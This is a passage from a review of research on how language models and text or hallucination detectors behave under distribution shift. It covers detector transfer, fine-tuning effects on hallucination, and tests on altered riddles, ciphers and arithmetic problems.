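| IntelLabs | 99.9% | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| MAGE | 52.9% | 80.1% | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| FAID | 83.2% | 3.5% | 92.4% | 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 78.4% |

This design can rule out the explanation that the new texts are simply harder. The detector trained on MAGE caught 3.8% of the machine-written texts in FAID, but the one trained on FAID caught 92.4%. The subject, the format and the models that wrote the texts all change together between the benchmarks, so we can't tell which difference matters.

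A shift can also make detection easier. The MIRAGE detector did better on the peer reviews in IntelLabs than on MIRAGE itself. The MAGE detector caught an average of 89.6% of the machine-written texts in HC3, an early collection of ChatGPT's answers, compared with 80.1% of those in MAGE.

To isolate the effect of text type, Shen and colleagues trained detectors on nine of MAGE's ten domains and tested them on the tenth, with the same set of text generators throughout. The detectors caught an average of 58.8% of machine-written texts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, with a range of 27.4% to 86.6% across domains. Each of these shift experiments used a single random seed, so small differences between the numbers may be due to chance.

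Those percentages understate the problem for someone using a detector, because Shen and colleagues set a separate threshold for each test set, using that set's human-written texts. A user would have to choose a threshold in advance. The detectors gave 3,019 of the 5,000 human-written texts from the held-out domains at least a 95% probability of being machine-written, so a 95% threshold would have misclassified 60% of the human-written texts.

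The experiment shows three different losses. One is in how accurately the two kinds of text can be separated, which changing the threshold cannot repair. AUROC, the probability that a random machine-written text gets a higher score than a random human-written one, was 0.982 on familiar domains and averaged 0.934 on unfamiliar ones. AUROC averages over all thresholds, and the share of machine-written texts caught at 1% false alarms fell much further. In a starker case, Liang and Li found that a RoBERTa detector trained on ChatGPT's text had an AUROC of 0.98 on text from Google's PaLM but caught only 46% of it at 1% false alarms.

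Calibration also worsened. Shen and colleagues' detectors gave 99.4% of the texts a probability below 5% or above 95%, but only 69% of these confident judgements were correct. Nearly all the confident mistakes were human-written texts labeled as machine-written.

The remaining loss comes from the threshold. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking of the texts doesn't change, but a threshold chosen beforehand produces many more false alarms. This loss is the easiest to repair, since a sample of human-written text from the new domain is enough to choose a new threshold. Restoring calibration requires examples of both human-written and machine-written text, and improving the separation between them usually requires further training.

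Training on more sources helps only in some cases. Shen and colleagues combined benchmarks in three ways and tested the detectors on a benchmark left out of training. The best AUROC was 0.61 on MAGE, 0.83 on FAID and 0.87 on MIRAGE, whereas detectors trained on the benchmark used for testing scored at least 0.97. On FAID, combined training did worse than training on MIRAGE alone, which gave 0.92.

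A modest amount of labeled text from the new domain can help more. A detector trained on FAID's academic texts correctly classified 72.7% of English-test essays as human, machine or mixed. Further training on a separate set of such essays raised this to 91.5%, close to the 93.7% it had achieved on academic texts. Since the extra training changed the detector and not the difficulty of the essays, this is good evidence that unfamiliarity caused most of the drop.

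### Hallucination detectors

Hallucination detectors have the same problem, and they can also carry over the hallucination rate of their training data. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combined six datasets in which people marked the false or unsupported words in model responses. It scored detectors by F1, which is high only if a detector finds most of the marked words and flags few others.

A hallucination detector fine-tuned on the RAGTruth dataset scored 0.84 on that dataset's summaries, but only 0.32 and 0.36 on two other collections of summaries. Hallucinations make up 3% of the words in the RAGTruth summaries, compared with 15% and 47% in the others. On all three, the detector predicted a rate close to the low one in its training data. Another detector, PsiloQA, was biased toward predicting hallucinations, because 96% of its training examples contained them. It scored 0.56 on a set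 of answers in which a third of the words were hallucinated, and 0.07 on a set in which 4% were.

This resembles the spam filter that kept classifying mail as if half of it were spam. But the datasets also differ in other ways. Their annotators followed different rules about which words to mark, so some of the drop may be concept shift, and many of the summaries in the third collection came from models that predate modern language models. The scoring method also favors detectors that flag little wherever most responses are clean, because a detector that flags nothing apparently gets a full score on any response without hallucinations. The predicted rates are stronger evidence than the F1 scores, because they can be compared directly with the rates in the training data.

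Huang and Lane found that GPT-5-mini, given instructions and time to reason but no fine-tuning, was the most consistent detector. It averaged 0.50 over six tasks, slightly below the RAGTruth detector's 0.52, but its scores varied much less between tasks. RAGTruth's own data make up about 41% of the benchmark, including all the examples for two of the tasks.

A fine-tuned detector can still transfer to new datasets. In *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to judge an answer using only the text of the question and answer. The detector, called HCPD, chooses criteria such as factual accuracy, gives each a weight and a score, and combines them into a total. It does this five times and averages the totals. When trained on one of three question-answering datasets, it remained accurate on the other two.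 It did somewhat worse on a fourth, which consists of conversations about a passage.

HCPD also transferred to answers from other language models. After training on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions, it had an AUROC of 0.86 on that model and between 0.79 and 0.93 on six others. In the worst transfer, on a different dataset, its AUROC was only 0.60. HCPD may usually transfer well because it uses only text, whereas several competing detectors use a model's internal activations, which differ between models.

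The comparison with competing detectors depends on how the answers are labeled. Yang and colleagues labeled an answer as a hallucination if it scored too low on an automatic measure of similarity to the reference answer, and trained HCPD to predict the same score. On the trivia questions, HCPD's AUROC was 0.06 higher than that of its closest competitor. When a language model supplied the training signal and the labels instead, the lead was less than 0.01. On longer passages continuing Wikipedia articles, HCPD scored 0.744 and perplexity alone scored 0.742.

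These results are compatible with Huang and Lane's, because AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks answers. A detector can have a high AUROC even if it greatly overestimates how common hallucinations are. Yang and colleagues did not test whether a threshold chosen on one dataset would work on another.

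## Experiments on language models with known training data

The researchers who tested these classifiers had the training sets, so they knew which inputs were new. Outsiders seldom know what a commercial language model was trained on, so they can only guess whether a prompt is out of distribution. Researchers can be most certain of the training data when they choose it themselves.

Experimenters who choose the training data can also test the same prompts on models trained on different data, as Shen and colleagues did with text detectors. These experiments are less realistic, because few experimenters can afford to train a large model from scratch. Many instead take an existing base model and control only the fine-tuning data. They then know whether a prompt is OOD relative to the fine-tuning data, but not how common it was in pretraining.

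### Letter puzzles

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They trained language models from scratch on puzzles about strings of letters. The puzzles use two operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, continuing from A after Z, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Told to apply F1 and then F2 to APPL, the model should write the intermediate result NCCY and then the answer CCYN.

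On pairs of operations that had occurred in training, every response was correct. On new pairs, almost no response had both the right steps and the right answer:

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Steps correct | Answer correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1–F1, F1–F2, F2–F1 | F2–F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1–F2, F2–F1, F2–F2 | F1–F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1–F2 | F2–F1 | 0% | 100% |
| F2–F1 | F1–F2 | 0% | 100% |

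In the first two rows, the models had practised each operation in both positions, but they still got the last step wrong. In one printed failure, a model trained only on F1–F2 had to apply F1 twice to HUSP, which should return HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first step, then moved the first letter to the end, as in training, and answered HFCU. The rare successes seem to be accidents. For a string such as ANAN, both operations give NANA, so a model that chooses the wrong one still gets the right answer. Only 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings have this property, or 0.006%, which rounds to the 0.01% in the table.

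In the last two rows, the models reached the right answer by the wrong steps. F1 changes the letters and F2 changes their positions, so applying them in either order gives the same result, and a model that keeps to the order it learned can still be right. Zhao and colleagues then added an operation that reverses the string, which gives a different result depending on whether it comes before or after F2. Models trained on F2 and reversal in one order got no answers right in the other.

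They also report 0% for pairs that include an operation absent from training, but this result was unavoidable because "F2" is an arbitrary label, and a model trained only on F1 has no information about what it means. The new pairs of known operations are better evidence, because the training data show what each operation does.

Changes of length had a similar effect. Models trained on strings of four letters scored 0% on strings of two, three, five or six. One model received the five letters IGLLQ and answered with four letters. The four-letter training data fit at least two rules, "transform the whole string" and "write four letters", and nothing in the data favours the first. Models trained only on two-step puzzles also failed on one-step and three-step ones. Performance on new lengths improved when the experimenters packed the training text into chunks, which exposed the models to a range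 of lengths. Filling up the inputs with blank padding did not help.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a form of pattern matching and not genuine logical inference. The results on new pairs support this for their models, which had evidently not learned the operations as parts they could recombine. But their fine-tuning result complicates the conclusion, because adding a 0.015% share of examples with an unseen pair was enough for a model to handle that pair. That few examples can't contain the answers for most strings, so the model must have reused much of what it already knew. Zhao and colleagues regard this fine-tuning as a patch that slightly widens the training distribution.

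They also prove two theorems, but neither settles the matter. One uses the total variation distance to limit the error after a shift, much like the limit for classifiers, so it allows failure without predicting it. The other is that the chance of success falls exponentially as a puzzle contains more new elements. Its proof assumes most of this conclusion, since it takes as given that each new element multiplies the chance of success by a factor below 1.

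### Larger models on the same puzzles

These models were tiny, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiments on models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. The larger ones did better on puzzles close to the training data but failed in the same way on distant ones. The researchers also fine-tuned two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, on the puzzles. Both scored 100% on pairs of operations they had seen in training. On a new pair of known operations, LLaMA scored 8.5% and Qwen 0.01%, and neither exceeded 0.3% on puzzles with one or three steps.

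The fine-tuned models were also sensitive to format. Randomly inserting, deleting or replacing tokens at a noise level of 5% reduced accuracy from 100% to 32% for LLaMA and 10% for Qwen. At 30% noise, accuracy was about 1% or lower for both. Some of these changes alter the task as well as its format. For example, deleting one of the two operations leaves a one-step puzzle, which models trained on two steps already failed.

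This answers the objection only in part. Each of the two large models was fine-tuned for 24,000 steps with 128 examples per step, or about three million examples of one narrow kind of puzzle, so their later failures don't measure what they could do before fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues report that the models answered the puzzles at random before fine-tuning, but the models had not yet learned what the labels F1 and F2 meant. A better test of scale would explain the operations in words, or train on many operations and lengths and hold some back for testing. The experiments do show that a larger model doesn't make up for a lack of variety in its training data.

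### Typos in a model that had never seen one

*At the Edge of Understanding* examined the internal states, rather than the answers, of the 25-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained on the typo-free TinyStories corpus. The model's internal state for each token after each layer is a list of 512 numbers. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds each state from a much larger set of features. A penalty keeps most features at zero, so the autoencoder can usually rebuild a familiar state from a few active features. It needs more features for an unfamiliar state, or rebuilds it less accurately.

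*At the Edge of Understanding* then added typos to stories by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing letters with nearby ones on the keyboard or changing capital letters. The number of different features active in a story rose almost in proportion to the share of words with typos. With a typo in every word, the number in the sixth layer was nearly 30% higher than for the clean story. A score that combines unusual features with reconstruction error averaged 528 on clean stories and 569 when half the words had typos. It was 558 for modern poetry and 600 for Shakespeare, so it responds to style as well as spelling.

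The researchers call the extra features spurious and infer that the model finds concepts the text does not contain, but the measurement doesn't establish this. They trained the autoencoder on the same clean stories as the model, so its training data didn't include states produced by typos either. It may need more features because it represents those states poorly, regardless of how the model processes them. Still, the model's internal states clearly move further from those seen in training as typos increase.

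To measure errors, which the story experiment didn't do, the researchers tested larger models with unknown training data on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model. Raising the share of words with typos to 75% lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by only another six points. The drop in accuracy is therefore far from proportional to the number of typos, unlike the rise in active features in the story model.

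Memorisation may explain part of the drop. On MMLU-CF, a benchmark designed to avoid questions that appear in models' training data, typos in 75% of the words lowered Llama's accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3%. This drop of 7.4 percentage points is about half the drop on MMLU with typos in only 5% of the words. A typo may stop a model from recognising a question it has memorised, although the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

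If the change in internal states causes the errors, reversing it should remove them. The researchers tested this with passages transcribed by speech-recognition software, which contain misheard and misspelled words. They fine-tuned Llama so that its features on these transcripts resembled those on the clean passages. Accuracy on questions about the transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%. But accuracy on the clean passages also rose, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so the gap shrank by only about one percentage point. Most of the gain therefore can't have come from repairing the effect of the shift.

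### Default answers to unfamiliar questions

Fine-tuning also affects how a language model answers questions outside its knowledge. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that the model's answers drift towards the responses paired with other unfamiliar questions in the fine-tuning data. Classifiers similarly drift towards a constant guess, but the language model's guess comes only from the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data.

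They propose the following mechanism. Fine-tuning penalises the model for giving a low probability to the target response. If the question is familiar, the base model already associates it with the answer, and fine-tuning can lower the penalty by drawing on that association. If it is unfamiliar, there is no such association, and learning the answer means memorising it from scratch. There is an easier way to lower the penalty, which is to learn what kind of response usually follows an unfamiliar question. The best single guess for all unfamiliar examples is the distribution P that minimises

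−Σ log P(yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the target response in unfamiliar example i. The minimum is reached when P(y) equals the share of those examples with response y.

For example, suppose the answers to the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions are half B and half C. A model that guesses evenly among A, B, C and D has a penalty of log 4, or 1.39, on each question. Guessing evenly between B and C lowers the penalty to log 2, or 0.69, without the model learning any facts. If the model learns to guess this way whenever a question is unfamiliar, it will do the same with new unfamiliar questions after training.

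Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B using MMLU. They rated a question's unfamiliarity by how badly the base model did on it when given a few examples. They fine-tuned one model on data in which the answers to both familiar and unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters, and another on data in which the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C.

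In an experiment with trivia questions, a model fine-tuned on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When the fine-tuning data instead gave "I don't know" as the response to unfamiliar questions, the model responded "I don't know" more often as familiarity fell. A control model was fine-tuned on just as many "I don't know" responses, but without matching them to unfamiliar questions, and its behaviour did not vary with familiarity. Abstention therefore depended on which questions were paired with "I don't know" in fine-tuning, not only on how often that response occurred.

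Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own responses, showed the same pattern. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. On a question with four choices, a blind guess has an expected score of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75. Models guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when doing so scored 0.

For longer texts, Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward model, a second model that scores responses during training. They argue that when a reward model is wrong about unfamiliar material, undeserved high scores do the most harm because they encourage the language model to make things up. They therefore trained a reward model on Llama's own attempts, in which responses about unfamiliar subjects mostly contained false statements and received low scores. In generated biographies, 64% of facts were true with this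 reward model, compared with 53% with a standard one and 47% without reinforcement learning. However, the standard reward model was trained on texts by GPT-3.5 and then scored texts by Llama, and this shift may explain some of the difference between the two.

These experiments control the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining data. A question counts as unfamiliar if the base model does badly on it, so the unfamiliar group may include questions that are hard for other reasons. Kang and colleagues say that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions better than partly familiar ones, and that they fine-tuned models only for specific tasks.

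### Later tests of the default-answer account

Several later experiments connect hallucination to fine-tuning on facts the base model doesn't know. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on text from larger models gave more wrong answers to questions they had not seen. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) restricted the fine-tuning responses to what the base model already knew. The most effective method kept a claim only if the base model could recall it consistently. This reduced false statements from Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B and made them better at declining questions they couldn't answer, while largely preserving their general abilities.

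Becker and colleagues take their results as confirmation that responses beyond the base model's knowledge drive hallucination. This is consistent with a default guess, but also with other mechanisms. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes hallucination after fine-tuning on unknown facts to the model forgetting known ones. Its remedy uses a snapshot of the model from early in fine-tuning as a teacher for the rest. Leaving unknown facts out of the fine-tuning data would help under either explanation. A default guess explains wrong answers to questions the model never knew the answer to, while forgetting explains wrong answers to questions it used to get right.

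Kang and colleagues tested mainly for the former. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) points out that they did not consider how unfamiliar examples affect a model's factual accuracy in general. There is evidence that unfamiliar examples can damage existing knowledge. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes models trained on facts about a known set of individuals and then fine-tuned on new individuals. Accuracy on the old individuals dropped rapidly, while the new facts took longer to learn. Mixing old facts into the new data only partly helped. These models were also confident in wrong answers as soon as they began to acquire knowledge in pretraining, so fine-tuning can't be the only source of confident errors.

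### Real prompts and 192 shifts

Seegmiller and Preum used real questions from WildChat instead of artificial ones. They kept about 479,000 English conversations and used only the opening prompt and the OpenAI model's reply from each. They divided these into 12 periods, nine places and eight groups of users defined by when people started using the service and how often they used it. They fine-tuned three base models, Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each of 27 sets of prompts and replies, producing 81 models.

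For each of the 192 shifts, Seegmiller and Preum compared two versions of the same base model on 100 prompts. They trained one version on data from a different period, group or place than the test prompts, and the other, which they call the oracle, on data matching the test prompts. GPT-4o judged which response was better. The table gives the average results for the model trained on mismatched data and the MAUVE scores, where a lower score means a larger shift.

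| Type of shift | Number of shifts | MAUVE | Losses | Wins | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The average loss rate over all three types is 73%, which Seegmiller and Preum describe as a large drop in performance. This is not an error rate, because a model could give accurate responses and still lose every comparison if the oracle's were slightly better. The loss rate also can't show whether a larger model copes better, because each model is compared with an oracle of its own size.

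On average across the time shifts, the mismatched models lost only about four percentage points more comparisons than the roughly 41% they would have lost to equally good models with the same number of ties. But a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on the first four periods lost 53% of comparisons and won 30% on prompts from four periods later. Both the losses and the measured distance between the prompts tended to increase with the delay.

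Shifts between user groups produced twice as many losses as shifts over time, even though the groups' prompts were slightly closer together by MAUVE, so distance doesn't explain the difference. For example, the MAUVE score between prompts from Tokyo and California was 0.54, the same as the average for shifts over time, yet the model trained on prompts from Tokyo lost 77% of its comparisons.

Part of the reason is how the researchers built the oracles. The oracle for time was trained on data from every period up to and including the test period, so some of its data came from the same pool as the mismatched model's. If the test prompts come from the last of the 12 periods, only about a twelfth of the oracle's examples come from that period. For user groups and places, the oracle was trained only on data from the matching group or place, and the mismatched model was trained on none of it. The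 two models' training data therefore differ much less in the comparison over time.

The extreme results for user groups and places still need explaining. General differences in the quality of the training data are unlikely to be the cause. If one group's data produced better models overall, those models should also have done better on other groups' prompts. But each group served as both the matching group and the mismatched one, and the mismatched model nearly always did worse. This design also rules out the possibility that some groups' prompts are merely harder.

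The oracle may have had an advantage because its training data included other prompts by the people who wrote the test prompts. Seegmiller and Preum removed duplicates and kept the oracle's training prompts separate from the test prompts, but the same user could appear in both sets. Frequent users often reuse a template, and Seegmiller and Preum found one such template several times in a sample of prompts they read. Both of the Massachusetts prompts they print ask for a "vividly detailed" story, and two of the Pennsylvania prompts ask for a script about college sports. If a few heavy users supply much of a group's data, the oracle was trained on near-copies of the test prompts. Its advantage would then come from similarities between prompts by the same users, not from any general difference between groups.

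The judge could also have biased the results, because language models used as judges sometimes favour the response in a particular position. Seegmiller and Preum instructed GPT-4o to ignore the order of the responses but don't report whether they varied it. Position bias is unlikely to be the main explanation, though, because a strong preference for the oracle's position should also have shown up in the comparisons over time, where the responses were probably more alike.

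A random split would help to separate these possibilities. Seegmiller and Preum ran one for the distance measures, using 72 pairs of random samples, but report none for the loss rates. That control would compare two models trained on different random samples from the same pool, which should win about equally often. It would reveal a bias in the judging but not the effect of repeated templates, because both models would have been trained on them. Measuring that effect would require putting all of each user's prompts in either the oracle's training data or the test set. If the oracle still won nearly every comparison, the losses would be much better evidence of a shift between whole groups.

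## Tests of large models on altered versions of familiar tasks

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of the largest language models, so researchers take a task that must be common in that data, such as a famous riddle, change it slightly and compare a model's accuracy on the two versions.

### Answering the famous question

Kalai and colleagues use the riddle about whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. A model trained on many remarks about how heavy lead is, but never on the riddle, may answer "lead". A model trained on many copies of the riddle may get an altered version wrong, answering that two pounds of feathers weigh the same as one pound of lead. Both answers often follow similar text but are wrong for the question asked.

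McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, explain such mistakes with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | answer) · P(answer).

P(answer) is how common the answer is overall, and P(prompt | answer) is how likely the prompt is given that answer. "They weigh the same" is never right for the altered riddle, so a perfect model would set P(prompt | answer) to zero for it, and the answer's popularity wouldn't matter. Real models only approximate these probabilities. Suppose "they weigh the same" is the right answer to 999 in 1,000 questions about feathers and lead, "the feathers" is the right answer to the other one, and the model estimates that the words "two pounds of feathers" are 100 times more likely to appear with "the feathers" than with "they weigh the same". The odds are then 999 to 100 in favour of the familiar answer, so the model gives it 91% of the time.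 If the model's estimate were 100,000 times instead, it would give the familiar answer only 1% of the time. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave roughly as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) calls this kind of error "phantom recall". It describes a test of models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants that keep the puzzle's form but change the answer. The models often gave the stock solution to the variants. Longer reasoning doesn't always prevent the error. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gives a version of Fibonacci's rabbit-breeding puzzle in which the first pair is permanently infertile. An ordinary model correctly answered that the population never grows. A reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before its answer, dismissed that reading as trivial, treated the infertility as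 temporary, and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

### Ciphers and other word tasks

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on pairs of tasks that take about the same work but differ in how often they appear online. One task was decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People on web forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used 3, and explanations of the cipher often use 1. These were the three most common shifts in C4, a public collection of web text that the researchers used in place of GPT-4's unknown training data.

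| Task for GPT-4 | Common version | Accuracy | Rarer version | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical | 80% | Reverse alphabetical | 32% |
| Sort numbers | Descending | 80% | Ascending | 82% |

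The formula (9/5)x + 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while (7/5)x + 31 has no special use. The last row is a control, because C4 mentions descending order only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order, whereas it mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. Accuracy differed greatly only between versions of a task that also differed greatly in frequency.

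GPT-4 also did worse when the correct output was improbable text. On a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, it decoded 51% of ordinary news sentences but only 13% of sentences made by replacing some words with unlikely ones and shuffling the order. Its mistakes often resembled ordinary English more than the original message. With a shift of 2, for example, it decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it" as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it".

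These results are from 2023, and the models had to answer without writing out any steps. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It scored 100% on first-letter acronyms and 99.9% on second-letter ones, and its scores on the common and rare versions of the other tasks were also similar. The gap returned on harder tasks. For example, when every word began with "i", o1-preview was worse at sorting words into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 92% for the most probable messages to 47% for the least probable.

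DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, showed some sign of the same effect. According to *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), the model decoded a cipher correctly but kept questioning the result because it made no sense in English. It then failed to encode a message. The demonstration used only a few queries, so it gives little indication of how often R1 would fail.

### Changed rules

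In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues changed the rules of a task instead of choosing a rarer version of it. For instance, the programming language Python numbers the items in a list from 0, and they asked models to work out what a program would do if Python numbered them from 1. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), the study used 11 such tasks, and the models included GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2.

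The models did substantially worse under the changed rules, even when they wrote out their reasoning. Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check to test whether the models had misunderstood the new rules. GPT-4 usually passed the check but still did worse on the task. Most scores were still above chance, which reciting the usual answers alone would not explain. The models seem to have learned part of a general procedure, along with habits that fit only the usual rules.

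*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found a similar drop in small models trained by reinforcement learning. On questions whose rules contradicted known facts, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.2%, down from 74.8% on an ordinary test set, and a 3-billion-parameter model scored 36.0%, down from 64.2%. These tasks differ from Wu and colleagues', and models of that size are a poor guide to the largest ones. The results for o1-preview are more encouraging, since taking second letters or sorting backwards also requires departing from the usual rule.

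### School arithmetic with new numbers

GSM8K is a widely used collection of school word problems. Its questions and answers are public, so models may have trained on them. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 new versions of each with different names and numbers. In a separate test, GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table shows the accuracy of five of the 25 models they tested.

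| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

GPT-4o scored almost the same with new names and numbers, and o1-mini scored slightly higher. o1-preview's score fell by 3.3 points, but the original set had only 100 questions, so the drop amounts to about three questions.

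The irrelevant clauses caused far more errors. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but the reasoning model o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Another problem gives current prices and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview took 10% off the current prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

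Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models were matching patterns from their training data and not reasoning logically. Nearly every number in a school exercise matters, so a model that has learned to use the numbers it is given will try to use the five small kiwis too. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem, without the extra clause, generally didn't restore their accuracy. But some of the clauses are less clearly irrelevant than the one about the kiwis. In one problem, the question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a careful person could wonder whether to count the donated ones.

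### Close variants in late 2026

The best current models still fail on simple questions, though rarely. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that change the names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

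The top five models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Much of that drop is arithmetic, because a model that erred at random on 2% of its answers would get 16 in a row right only 72% of the time. The best models do better than this because their errors are concentrated in a few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first, was right on 97.8% of single tries, and its chance of getting a question right four times in a row averaged 97.5%, so it nearly always fails on the same questions. Weaker models vary more from one try to the next.

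Kelly and colleagues wrote both the originals and the variants for this test, so the gap between 97% and 86% doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliar prompts. The top 12 models scored about the same on both. The analysis of wrong answers is more relevant. In 8% of them, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the changed detail, while 73% came from misreading the picture. About 9% of answers across all 18 models were wrong, so the first kind of mistake occurred in less than 1% of all answers.

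That share depends on how many of the questions are likely to cause the mistake, so it doesn't show how often a model makes it when given an altered riddle. It also doesn't measure how often models err in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of an earlier group of models had answered incorrectly, although they finished collecting them before 16 of the 18 tested models came out.

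### Unfamiliar or just harder?

An altered task may be harder as well as less familiar, and then lower accuracy isn't evidence about the training data. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found this problem in GSM-Symbolic. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, they showed that the new questions contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers doesn't increase significantly. Larger numbers make the sums harder, even if the reasoning is the same.

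Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the open-weight models with a method that allows for some templates being harder than others. The drop was statistically significant in only eight models, and in four of those it stopped being significant once they accounted for the size of the numbers. When they had the models write a short program to do the arithmetic, the size of the numbers no longer had a significant effect. A drop that isn't significant may still be real, especially with only 100 original questions, and the retest covered only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Still, the retest removes much of the support for a general claim that these models only recite. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under some critics' assumptions, but they don't think extensive statistical testing adds much.

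Some of the other tests control for difficulty. On messages encoded with a shift cipher, GPT-4 decoded 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. By any plausible measure, a shift of 2 is not that much harder to decode than shifts of 1 and 3.

Researchers can also alter a task to make it easier. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes famous puzzles changed so that the answer is trivial. Even reasoning models gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time. Every model did better when the researchers moved the same trivial problem to a setting that didn't resemble the original puzzle. The problem required the same reasoning in both settings, so the resemblance must have caused part of the failure.

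*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with 100 adults on riddles and altered versions of them. In one of the 30 riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The table gives the average accuracy of each group.

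| | Real riddles | Altered, literal versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In about nine in ten of their errors on the altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick when there was none. The altered riddles were clearly easier for people, but that doesn't prove they are easier for models. In Kelly and colleagues' data, for example, models tended to do best on the types of question that people did worst on.

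A memorisation test gives more direct evidence. Fascendini and colleagues showed each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. One model reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to answer the altered version correctly. Difficulty alone would not obviously explain why models did worse on altered versions of riddles they had memorised better.

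The results apply to quick answers, because none of the nine models used its reasoning mode and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. The models still differed widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 91% over both kinds of riddle, and DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 58.5%.

### Counting letters

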